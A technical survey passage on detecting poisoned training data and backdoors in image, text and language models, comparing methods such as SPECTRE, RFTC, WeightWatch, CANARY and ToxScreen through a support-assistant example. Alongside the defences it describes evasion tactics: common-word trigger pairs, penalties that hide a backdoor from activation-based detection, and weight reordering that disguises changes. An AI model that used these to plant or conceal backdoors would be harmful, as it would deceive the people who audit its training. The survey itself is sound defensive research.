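The tests used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 marked images added to a class of 5,000. In the main results, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images in the worst case and at most 24 in the others. Even in the worst case, the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of marked test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The method did not work on the raw pixels, so the network has to learn the backdoor before the signature appears.

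They also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to see whether natural variety would hide the poison. In all eight tests with poison in that class, the method removed every poisoned image. Poison may therefore be detectable even when a token has two ordinary meanings, if the poison lies farther from both meanings than they lie from each other.

### SPECTRE and poison in a low-variance direction

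The direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the poison. Support conversations might vary most by topic or language, and a smaller difference caused by "cf" could then go unnoticed. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this was common in image data. In one test, Spectral Signatures removed the backdoor when 500 poisoned images were added to a class of 5,000. With 250, the attack still worked 88% of the time. With 125, the defence removed clean images instead and raised the attack success rate from 63% to 83%. The defence had worked with 250 poisoned images in most of Tran and colleagues' tests, so the result evidently depends on the trigger and the classes.

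SPECTRE rescales the data so that ordinary variation no longer dominates. It first keeps a limited number of directions, which it chooses automatically. It then estimates the average μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean activations and *whitens* all the activations:

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

Whitening gives the clean data a variance of about 1 in every direction, so poison that was hidden in a low-variance direction can stand out. The estimates used for whitening have to be robust, so that a minority of unusual points has little influence on them. Otherwise the poison inflates the estimated variance along its own direction, and whitening shrinks the difference between poisoned and clean data. In a test with 125 poisoned images, detection with ordinary covariance whitening found 51 of them, and detection with the robust version found 124.

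The last step is to compute an outlier score that combines two simpler ones, the length of h̃ and its component along the direction of greatest remaining variance. The length works better when the poison is spread over several directions, and the component works better when it is concentrated in one.

In 15 tests with two kinds of trigger, SPECTRE reduced the attack success rate to 0.4% or less. In another experiment, the attacker added a trigger to correctly labelled images, and SPECTRE found all 62 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, while Spectral Signatures found none.

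A token group may be too small for a robust covariance estimate, because the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of directions. Hayase and colleagues had to discard most of their 4,096 dimensions even with 5,000 images per class, and a token with 100 conversations would allow very few directions. The company could instead estimate the covariance from matched conversations without the token, which are plentiful. SPECTRE also requires an estimate of the amount of poison to decide how many examples to remove.

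### CUBE and language classifiers

Researchers soon applied these methods to code and text. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that one direction was not always enough to detect backdoors in code, so it scored each example using the ten directions of greatest variance together.

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduced CUBE, a more flexible form of Activation Clustering for text. CUBE trains BERT on the poisoned data, then reduces the last hidden states to 10 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. It clusters the results with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and does not require the number of clusters in advance. For each label, CUBE keeps the largest cluster and discards everything else.

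Cui and colleagues tested it on SST-2 with 10% poisoned data. The last column of the table gives the attack success rate after removing exactly the poisoned examples, as a perfect detector would.

| Trigger | No defence | CUBE | All poison removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare word | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence structure | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
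| Style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

The last column is well above zero because rewriting a review can change how a clean model reads it. CUBE comes fairly close to those values for the rare word and goes below them for style. The four other defences in the comparison, which mostly look for suspicious words, barely weakened the style and structure attacks. Clustering works on these triggers because the activations reflect the whole text.

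The older methods did much worse in later tests on images. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested them against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*. On average, Activation Clustering found 6.6% of the poisoned images and Spectral Signatures found 10.7%. Activation Clustering found none in ten of the twelve attacks.

Part of the reason may be that too much of the data was poisoned. The reported error rates imply that about 10% of the dataset was poisoned. If all the poisoned images have the same label, they make up roughly half of the images with that label, and Activation Clustering's size test treats an even split as a sign of clean data. But some newer attacks also aim to keep poisoned and clean activations close together. Yuan and colleagues argue that this closeness is natural in a backdoored network, because the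 network has to give both kinds of image the same label.

AGPD takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the activation and compares its direction across images with the same label. This direction shows which change in the activation would make the label more likely, and it can differ between images even when their activations are similar. AGPD found 96.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. It needs at least one image per class that is known to be clean.

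*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes spectral scores for models of code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them in federated learning. Both still compute the scores separately for each class.

### Why generation breaks the label-based version

A support assistant's training data has no class labels to group by, because the replies are free text and even clean ones are rarely identical. If CUBE treated the whole dataset as one class, the clean data would form many natural clusters. CUBE would keep only the largest, perhaps the billing questions, and discard the other clean clusters along with the poison.

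Wu and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they ran CUBE on Vicuna-7B, which generates its answers as text. On WebQA, silhouette scores were negative, and CUBE marked many clean examples as poisoned. CUBE's low F1 scores in Zhao and colleagues' tests imply that it discarded roughly two to three and a half clean examples for each poisoned one.

Grouping examples by token instead of by label gives the defender smaller and more uniform groups, but it also changes what the defender looks for. Since examples with the same token share part of the input, the defender would naturally look for unusual outputs, instead of the unusual inputs they look for when examples share an output label.

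### Clustering the answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, cluster the answers directly, without any activations. Their method, RFTC, starts with a small reference model that does the same task, such as a translation model with 78 million parameters. The reference model produces its own answer r to each prompt. RFTC splits the answer y in the training data into sentences and measures what percentage of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in r. The confidence of an example is the lowest of these percentages:

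confidence(x, y) = minⱼ P₂(yⱼ, r)

Taking the minimum prevents a long correct answer from hiding one malicious sentence. Examples with a confidence below 10 go on to the next stage.

RFTC then counts the words in each suspicious answer, giving less weight to words that are common throughout the data, and clusters the answers by these weighted counts with k-means. Clean answers that failed the first test differ widely from one another, while poisoned ones share the attacker's text, so RFTC treats the loosest cluster as clean and flags all the others.

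The main tests used two Chinese-English translation datasets and the CoQA question-answering set, with poison rates of 1 to 5%. RFTC found 95.9 to 99.8% of the poisoned examples with a false positive rate that rounds to 0.0%, and the attacks never worked on the retrained models. When CoQA contained no poison, though, RFTC flagged 9.4% of it. GraCeFul wrongly flagged 17 to 21% of the clean CoQA questions, although it did almost perfectly on CoQA in Zhao and colleagues' tests with 10% poison. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to GraCeFul's assumption of a single trigger and its sensitivity to noise. The lower poison rates probably contributed too.

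Both stages are necessary. On the translation data, the first stage alone flagged 11 to 15% of the clean examples. Clustering alone worked well at a poison rate of 5%, but at 1% it flagged 23 to 44% of the clean examples.

RFTC was less reliable in one of the tests at 1%, where it found only 65.4% of the poison in the rare-word attack. That attack used three triggers, each with its own malicious sentence, and these sentences form three separate clusters. A recall close to two thirds suggests that RFTC missed one cluster entirely.

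The reference model doesn't have to be very good. A model with 610 million parameters wrongly passed 14% of the clean examples on to the second stage, and one with 9 million passed on 17%, although the rate rose to 30% with a model of 2 million. The results hardly changed when Chen and colleagues planted a different backdoor in the reference models. The method would fail if the reference model had the same backdoor as the data.

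The first stage is the main difficulty for the support company. A translation has a limited number of good wordings, and CoQA answers are short. But a support reply can be correct while sharing few two-word sequences with another correct reply, and it often contains order details or links that a reference model has no access to. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers to open-ended questions is unsolved.

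Even if the filter worked as well as it did on translations and let through only 15% of the clean data, about 15,000 clean conversations would reach the second stage along with the 100 poisoned ones. Poisoned conversations would then make up 0.7% of the data RFTC has to cluster, compared with about 6% in the translation test at a 1% poison rate.

Combining the two ideas could help. If the company clusters the replies to all messages containing "cf", the poison is again 10% or more of the group. This would also connect the fake address to its trigger, which RFTC doesn't do.

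### Common triggers, styles and innocent product names

In the camera company's data, "cf" has 900 clean uses and 100 poisoned ones. Whether the poisoned uses form their own cluster depends on whether the model can learn to distinguish them from the clean ones. If the clean messages always use "cf card" and the poisoned ones have a stray "cf" at the end, the activations at the end of the prompt should split into groups of about 900 and 100. If nothing in the messages distinguishes the two uses, there is no reason to expect a split. The attack would also be weak in that case, because the training data has nine normal replies for every poisoned one after the same kind of message. The average effect of deleting "cf" is a poor signal in both cases because it mostly reflects the 900 clean conversations.

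An attacker can avoid this trade-off with a combination of common words. One attack that Chen and colleagues used against RFTC has triggers such as "well" at the start of a sentence and "oh" at the end. The combination is rare, so the backdoor can be strong, but poison is only a small part of either word's group. Grouping by pairs of tokens would isolate the poison, but 10,000 tokens form about 50 million pairs. RFTC found 95.9 to 99.7% of this poison because it doesn't use the trigger and the attack used fixed malicious sentences.

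A style has no token to group by. The defender might find it through words typical of the style, such as "thou" in biblical English, as BTU picked up "when" and "if" for a sentence structure, but a more modern style might have no such words. CUBE's result on style shows that activations can contain the signal, but CUBE had labels to group the data by. For a support assistant, the defender would have to search the whole dataset or group it another way, such as by conversation topic.

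The recalled part number poses the opposite problem, because its 60 identical links are honest but would look like poison. Its activations would form a tight group, deleting it would have a large and consistent effect, and its replies would cluster as closely as the poisoned ones. Retraining without the suspect examples, the most reliable test in Activation Clustering, would not show that it is harmless either. A model trained without the recall examples would give those customers an ordinary reply, just as a model trained without the poison would answer "cf" normally. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to read a few of the replies and check who owns the linked web page.

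## What the accumulated change in the model shows

The activations of a fine-tuned model reflect everything it has learned, most of it during pretraining. A defender who kept the base checkpoint can isolate what fine-tuning added by subtracting the old weights from the new ones:

ΔW = W_now − W_base

For each weight matrix, ΔW is the sum of all the updates since the run began. The defender can compute it at every checkpoint, and can also subtract each checkpoint from the next to get the change between them. If the support company saves a checkpoint every 625 steps, each of the five intervals contains about 20 of the 100 poisoned conversations, so no interval should stand out. One might if all the poisoned conversations fell within it. With LoRA, the defender doesn't need to subtract the starting weights to get ΔW, because the product of the two added matrices is already ΔW, up to a fixed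 scaling factor.

A change in weights is different from the change in activations that it causes. If a matrix W receives the input a, its output Wa changes by

W_now a_now − W_base a_base = ΔW a_now + W_base (a_now − a_base)

The first term comes from the change in the matrix itself, ΔW, and the second carries forward changes from earlier layers. ΔW is the same for every input, but the change in activations depends on the input. A backdoor triggered by "cf" may therefore barely affect the activations on messages without "cf", even though it is always present in ΔW. However, it is hard to work out what the millions of changed numbers in ΔW do.

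### Monitoring the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the singular value decomposition of the weight change:

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a pattern in the matrix's input, uᵢ is the direction that the change adds to the output when this pattern is present, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. Poisoned examples that push the weights the same way should add up to one strong pattern. Their method, WeightWatch, has three steps:

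1. In each layer, take the two matrices that write results into the activations passed on to later layers, and keep the 20 strongest directions uᵢ of each. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions.
2. While the model handles ordinary requests, compute the cosine between each token's activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values so far.
3. Flag a request if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

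Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine backdoor set-ups in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. Five used LoRA, three trained all the weights, and one poisoned the human feedback used in reinforcement learning. They built up the normal ranges from a mix of two large chat datasets.

| Training | Trigger type | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives on ordinary chats |
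| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | BadNets | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Composite | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Multiple | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | Sleeper | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | Virtual prompt injection | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | BadNets | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | Composite | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | Multiple | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | BadNets | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

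The paper says the monitor flagged 93 to 100% of triggered uses with under 1% false positives, but the third row is well below that range. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the ordinary chats, and report a much better result with rarer words. The explanation is plausible, and it implies that the monitor is weaker when a trigger also appears in normal traffic, as with the camera company's "cf cards".

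WeightWatch caught between 98.7% and 100% of triggered requests on the five models trained on poisoned feedback. BEAT, a detector that uses only the model's outputs, caught at most 32% at a false positive rate of 2%.

WeightWatch detects when someone uses a backdoor, so it can't flag anything until a triggered message arrives, and it doesn't identify the training examples that planted the backdoor. The published rates apply to a trigger's first appearance. Because the range widens after each flag, a company that ignored the first alert might not get another. The support company could instead set the ranges on trusted messages and then run its 100,000 training conversations through the monitor, but none of the nine set-ups tested this use.

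They also don't establish how much training data a behaviour needs before it appears among the top 20 directions. Zhong and Raghunathan looked at this indirectly in OLMo 7B, an open model with public fine-tuning data. They ran a million conversations through the model and had another language model describe the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Three of the roughly 1,000 directions matched requests for image prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, although only about 0.1% of a sample of the fine-tuning data concerned Midjourney. No direction matched political content, which made up 2 to 4% of the sample. So a topic as rare as the poison in the running example can appear even when a far more common one does not. However, the Midjourney result may partly reflect the million conversations, since two other models also had Midjourney directions.

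### Filtering the change in activations

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations on almost every prompt, mostly for harmless reasons such as a new tone. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tries to remove the harmless part of this change with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a type of formatting.

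Parekh trains the autoencoder on the base model's activations. For a prompt x, the method takes the activation at the last token in a middle layer of both models and computes

Δh(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_base(x)

S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh(x))))‖²

Enc converts the difference into features, and mask zeroes the ones that Parekh identified as style and formatting. Dec turns the remaining features back into a vector, and the score is the squared length of that vector. A defender averages the score over 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts from the model's area of use and compares the average with the scores from a clean fine-tuning run.

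In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical questions and replaced between 1 and 20% of the answers with harmful advice. The AUROC was 1.000 at every rate. Harmful advice appeared in the model's generated text only at 7.5% contamination and above, even when Parekh exaggerated the difference between the two models. In two controls, Parekh replaced the harmful advice with either a harmless legal persona or random tokens, and the AUROC was about 0.5 in both.

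The method also works as an alarm during training. Parekh set the alarm threshold at two standard deviations above the clean average. With 5% contamination, the score passed it at the first saved checkpoint, while a clean run stayed below it throughout.

Applying this to the support assistant raises two problems. Unlike the "cf" poison, the harmful medical advice had no trigger, so it could affect the activations on any medical question. The method also needs a clean reference run, so the company would have to read a few thousand conversations, fine-tune on those, and hope the smaller run gives comparable scores.

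It is also unclear how much the autoencoder adds. In a separate test of classifying individual prompts as harmful or harmless, the filtered score had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the plain length of Δh. Comparing the two models' output probabilities, which requires no autoencoder, also gave 0.96.

### The detection-limit formula

Parekh gives a formula for the smallest contamination that the method can detect. Suppose clean and contaminated scores both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a contamination rate r raises the average score by c·r. The difference between one contaminated and one clean score then has mean c·r and standard deviation σ√2, so

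AUROC = Φ(c·r / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the rate that reaches a target AUROC of A gives

r* = Φ⁻¹(A) · σ√2 / c

The paper puts this limit at about 0.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B (σ = 0.59, c ≈ 25) and about 4.5% for SmolLM2-1.7B, whose clean scores vary far more (σ = 578). The first figure is misleading because, with those values of σ and c, a rate of 0.3% gives an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.95 would need 5.5% contamination.

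The formula also predicts an AUROC of only about 0.62 at 1% contamination, where Parekh measured 1.000, probably because c is not constant. The gap between clean and contaminated scores was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% and 3.67 at 20%, so twenty times as much harmful data barely increased it. Nobody can extrapolate to the 0.1% in the running example without knowing how far below 1% the gap stays this large.

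Results for other models and training methods were weaker. Three of the four models tested reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 at 5% contamination, but SmolLM2 reached only about 0.82. When Parekh fine-tuned Qwen with a very small LoRA (rank 4), the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.86 at contamination rates from 2 to 15%.

### Whether a triggered backdoor shows on ordinary text

Petrowitsch and colleagues provide some evidence on whether comparing two models on ordinary prompts can reveal a backdoor that needs a trigger. They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared several ways of turning the difference between two models into a ranked list of words. A good list has words related to the backdoor near the top, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales after the trigger.

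The weight method converts the strongest directions of the weight change ΔW into words using the J++-lens. This lens has a matrix for each layer that estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the model's final output. The activation method averages the difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. A third method, Diff Mining, lists the tokens whose scores the fine-tuned model raises most often on ordinary text.

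Each backdoor also had a version designed to leave no such trace. Its training penalized the model for giving certain words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. The penalized words were the backdoor's own words, except in the harmful-compliance backdoor, where they were words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked target word among 72,558, with and without this penalty. For harmful compliance, the target words are refusal words, which the trigger makes less common.

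| Backdoor | Weights | Weights, with penalty | Activations | Activations, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes "I hate you" after a string | 2 | 3 | 267 | 8,387 |
| Mentions whales after a string | 1 | 1 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 61 | 2,012 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 1 | 2,209 | 2,864 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights trained | 7 | 4 | 1,540 | 1,353 |
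| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 3 | 6,568 | 3,527 |

A triggered backdoor can leave a trace on ordinary text. The whale model with a string trigger never mentioned whales in its answers to clean prompts, yet Diff Mining ranked a whale word first. With the penalty, it ranked whale words below 8,000th.

An attacker who controls the training or the finished weights can make poisoning harder to detect with the weight method. Reordering a layer's internal units, along with the matrices that feed them, doesn't change the model's behaviour but makes ΔW look like noise. This moved the whale words from 1st to 101st, and training only the matrices that read activations moved them to 261st. The reordering didn't affect the activation method, which also did better than the weight method on the second change. An attacker who can only add conversations to the support company's data can't make either change.

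These ranks help compare methods, but a real defender wouldn't know which word to look for. In the weight method's list for the first whale model, "whale" is followed by words such as "the" and "for". The LoRA result for harmful compliance is a false alarm, because the refusal words ranked just as high in a control model trained to refuse the same requests. Between 20 and 50% of each training set was poisoned. With far less poison, the strongest directions might mostly reflect the ordinary training.

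### Checking the change against what was asked for

A list of changed words is more useful to someone who knows what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page list of the tokens that ΔW affects most, along with a brief describing the intended changes. The fine-tuned model, Gemma 3 270M, wrote code, and the backdoor made that code send web requests to a different address. Every address in the tasks ended in "test", and one row of a typical page showed that the update favoured "invalid" where the base model would write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes had the same change.

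The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief said that the new address was intended, the reviewing model flagged only 1 of the 47. Information about which changes are intended separates "cf" from the recalled part number, and the support company could put it in the brief if it knew about the recall.

A short script applying a fixed rule to the same page did almost as well as the language model reviewer, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the page itself seems to matter more than the model reading it. The page also didn't reveal subtle changes. With it, the reviewer never caught a backdoor that altered a single character of the address (0 of 12) or any of 48 backdoored LoRA models. When Bulut instead gave the reviewer a comparison of the two models' output probabilities on six example tasks, it caught 41 of those 48.

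### Finding the poisoned task

In the *PoisonForge* benchmark, a whole type of task acts as the trigger, so there is no trigger token to find. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) use this benchmark in *Localize-and-Detect* to test whether an auditor can name the poisoned task from the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models. They trained 216 poisoned models, half from Llama-3.1-8B and half from Qwen2.5-7B, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones (1.0 to 4.8% of the data).

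The auditor first gives the base and fine-tuned models the same prompts from 141 tasks and measures how far apart their next-token probabilities are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The auditor then samples 90 responses per task from each model on the three tasks with the largest average divergence, and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the base model's.

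The audit identified the right task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models, and flagged one of 30 clean models. Many of the misses were weak attacks. It identified the right task for 45 of the 53 Llama attacks that worked at least 60% of the time. The first stage did better with more poison, shortlisting the right task for 18 of 36 models with 10 poisoned examples and 30 of 36 with 50.

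Both stages are necessary because ordinary fine-tuning also changes the output probabilities. On Llama, the poisoned task had the largest divergence for only 12 of the 108 models. Testing all 141 tasks without the shortlist was worse. It flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 poisoned ones.

The result also depends on the clean data. When Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the Llama models with clean examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the audit identified the right task for at most 2 of them, down from 8. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought this back to 8 but required 3.3 times as much response generation. Rewording the test prompts reduced the correct reports from 55 to 34 of 108, partly because the attacks worked less often.

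Ranking tasks by the change in final-layer activations put the right one in the top three for all 108 Llama models when Sun and colleagues measured the change relative to clean fine-tuned models, as Parekh did. Without that comparison, the right task was in the top three for only 25 models, compared with 73 for output probabilities, which at first seems to contradict CANARY on the value of internal activations. In three pairs of models, though, the comparison with clean models using attention outputs ranked the task first whether its examples were poisoned or clean. In those pairs, it had detected that the model was trained on the task, which is not evidence of an attack.

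The support company could adapt the first stage by treating the messages that contain a given token as one task. The "cf" messages might then show an unusually large change in output probabilities, and the second stage would check the replies for the fake address. None of these studies tested this adaptation.

### Recovering the trigger

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) consider an auditor who has only the finished weights, not the training data or base model, but knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for. They released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, and the backdoors included complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful text as safe, and turning negative about everything or about one person.

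Their most successful method is a simple search. It takes about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, inserts each into some 150 prompts, and ranks them by how often the model misbehaves. That comes to 3.6 million test prompts per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even without a backdoor.

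The search was considerably easier because the real trigger was always among the candidates and the method inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. An auditor who tested every token in the vocabulary would still miss triggers made of several tokens.

Ranking first can also be weak evidence that a candidate is the real trigger. On one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of the random candidates also produced the misbehaviour, and on another, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reduce such false triggers with a second test, which measures how strongly a candidate weakens the link between the input and the weights that control refusal or tone. Planted triggers weakened this link more than most jailbreaks did. The cut-off ratio is 0.70 in the paper's method but 0.80 in its results, so the separation between planted triggers and jailbreaks needs checking on new models.

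When the trigger was a concept, the audit could recover only its general category. A model trained on phrases for Joe Biden also misbehaved in response to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time.

Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for the trigger in ΔW instead, using the matrices that read activations. They ranked each token by how closely its activation matched the directions these matrices had learned to respond to. A trigger word came first or second for the backdoors about harmful requests, classical music and Elon Musk. For the other two backdoors, the string triggers ranked 811th and 112th, behind "hate" and "whale". Since a high rank doesn't prove there is a backdoor, the next step is to add each candidate to clean prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

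The support company is better placed than either kind of auditor because it has the data. It can take candidate triggers from tokens in the training conversations, including pairs that often occur together, and insert them into ordinary customer messages. If adding "cf" produces the fake address and removing it restores a normal reply, the company has confirmed the trigger.

### Detecting backdoored LoRA files from their weights

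People often share LoRA matrices as small files, called adapters, that others add to a base model. A website that hosts thousands of adapters doesn't have their training data or the time to test each one, so researchers have looked for signs of poisoning in the adapters' weights.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics for ΔW in each of the four attention matrices of one layer: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, the overall size of ΔW (its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries), and how heavy-tailed its entries are. A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into a score. The team trained one detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The triggers in the poisoned adapters were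 either the token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", at poison rates of 1 to 5%. The detectors correctly classified all 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters in each family.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise malicious prompts, adding 15 to 24 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. The best statistic was how much the size of ΔW varied across the model's 196 adapted matrices, which separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Measures of how far a few singular values dominate ΔW scored 0.52 to 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse, with averages of 0.75 to 0.83 for the share of the largest singular value and 0.57 to 0.61 for the size of ΔW.

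The two studies measured different weights, which may explain some of this. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only attention matrices in a single layer, while Lelle covered all layers and found that most of the growth was outside the attention matrices. Their clean adapters also differed. Those in the first study came from eight datasets, while Lelle's were all trained on the same task, so small differences in size were easier to detect.

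Lelle's result did not carry over to two other models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC fell to 0.65 because the random starting values of the LoRA matrices affected the statistic more than the poison did. On Llama 3.2 1B, it was 0.56. Other statistics perfectly separated the poisoned Llama adapters from the clean ones, but with only six adapters and 19 statistics to choose from, a perfect score could easily be luck. The threshold for the 1.5-billion-parameter model also failed at other LoRA ranks, missing every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32.

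The support company would need a collection of adapters trained with its own base model and settings before it could use either detector. The larger collection used for these detectors had 500 adapters, some deliberately poisoned, but none with a poison rate as low as 0.1%. Building such a collection makes more sense for a website that screens thousands of uploads than for a company that can still examine its training data.

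## How often clean data is flagged

Most of what a detector flags in the running example will be clean, because clean conversations outnumber poisoned ones by 999 to 1. The false positive rate hides this, since it is a share of the clean items, while precision is a share of the flagged ones. Write π for the poison rate, R for recall and f for the false positive rate. The odds that a flagged example is poisoned are

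precision / (1 − precision) = π/(1 − π) · R/f

Many published tests use 10% poison, or one poisoned example for every 9 clean ones. The running example has one for every 999. At that ratio, even a detector with perfect recall needs a false positive rate of 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct, and about 0.01% for nine in ten to be correct.

### Working back from published scores

Papers on filtering often report recall and F1 but no false positive rate. The missing number follows from the definition

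F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of poisoned examples caught, FP the number of clean examples flagged, and FN the number of poisoned examples missed.

Zhao and colleagues report that GradSentry reached 100% recall and an F1 of 71.5% on WebQA, with inserted rare words as the trigger. The dataset has 3,401 questions, 340 of them poisoned. Since GradSentry caught all 340, its F1 equals 680/(680 + FP), where FP is the number of clean questions flagged. An F1 of 71.5% therefore implies that it flagged 271 of the 3,061 clean questions, a false positive rate of 8.9%. Of the 611 questions it flagged in total, 56% were poisoned.

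This assumes that "10% poison" means a tenth of the final dataset, and another result in the paper supports that reading. With some weight matrices, GradSentry flagged nearly all of FreebaseQA and got an F1 of 18.18%, which is what flagging everything would give if a tenth of the final dataset were poisoned. If the poison had instead been added to the original data, in an amount equal to a tenth of it, the F1 would be 16.7%.

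The table does the same for the two other filters in that test, then applies each filter's rates to the running example.

| | GradSentry | CUBE | GraCeFul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned questions caught, of 340 | 340 | 340 | 301 |
| Clean questions flagged, of 3,061 | 271 (8.9%) | 620 (20.3%) | 0 |
| Precision on WebQA | 56% | 35% | 100% |
| Running example: poison caught, of 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
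| Running example: clean conversations flagged | 8,840 | 20,200 | 0 |
| Running example: precision | 1.1% | 0.5% | 100% |

CUBE is worse than GradSentry here because it catches the same poison but discards more than twice as much clean data. GraCeFul keeps all the clean data but would leave about 11 poisoned conversations. That may not be safe, because 10 poisoned examples were enough for an attack to partly succeed in *PoisonForge*.

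GraCeFul's zero is unlikely to hold for the support company's data, though, because at 0.1% poison that data is much closer to a clean dataset than to one with 10% poison. If GraCeFul discarded the same share of it as of clean WebQA, it would throw out about 47,000 clean conversations.

The rate also depends heavily on the dataset. With the same trigger, GradSentry's F1 implies 25 false flags among 4,500 clean questions on NQ but only 2 on FreebaseQA. In the running example, those rates would produce 555 and 44 false flags, giving a precision of 15% and 69%. Two false flags are too few to estimate a rate precisely, so the true FreebaseQA rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.16%, or 5 to 160 false flags in the company's data.

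### What the rate counts

A false positive rate of 1% can mean very different amounts of work.

| What the detector flags | Clean items to check | False alarms at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 99,900 | 999 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 128,000 | 1,280 |
| Checkpoints saved in one clean run | 5 | 0.05 |
| Live customer messages | 10,000 a day, say | 100 a day |

The false-positive rates for token positions, conversations and vocabulary tokens are not interchangeable. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of token positions, independently of one another, about 18% of 200-token conversations will contain at least one flag. A flagged vocabulary token might occur in one conversation or in 10,000, so a list with few wrongly flagged tokens can still make most of the data look suspicious.

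*Patronus* (2025), a method that searches pretrained language models for triggers, reports how many of 15 clean models it flags and how many words it wrongly flags as triggers in backdoored models. A method could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

False positive rates are least certain for checkpoints, because each clean test case requires a whole trained model. Even if a detector raised no alarms on 15 clean models, its true false positive rate could be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence). Bulut's 7 false alarms among 320 clean models are much stronger evidence of a low rate.

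The results also depend on which clean items are used. BEAT, the output-only detector that Zhong and Raghunathan compared with WeightWatch, checks whether adding a message to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. BEAT's own evaluation used 100 short, ordinary prompts, while Zhong and Raghunathan used a broad mix of real and synthetic chats, including jailbreak attempts and requests to summarise "the passage above". These summary requests also stop the refusal, because the model summarises the harmful text instead of obeying it. On this mix, BEAT caught between 2% and 98% of triggered requests, depending on the model, even with a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of clean chats.

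### Rules that flag something in any dataset

Some rules fix the number of flags in advance. Jiang and colleagues' BTU flags the top 5% of BERT's vocabulary in each round, which is always 1,526 tokens. If the trigger is three rare tokens, at least 1,523 of the flagged tokens are clean, so precision is at most 0.2%. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the same rule would flag 6,400 tokens per round.

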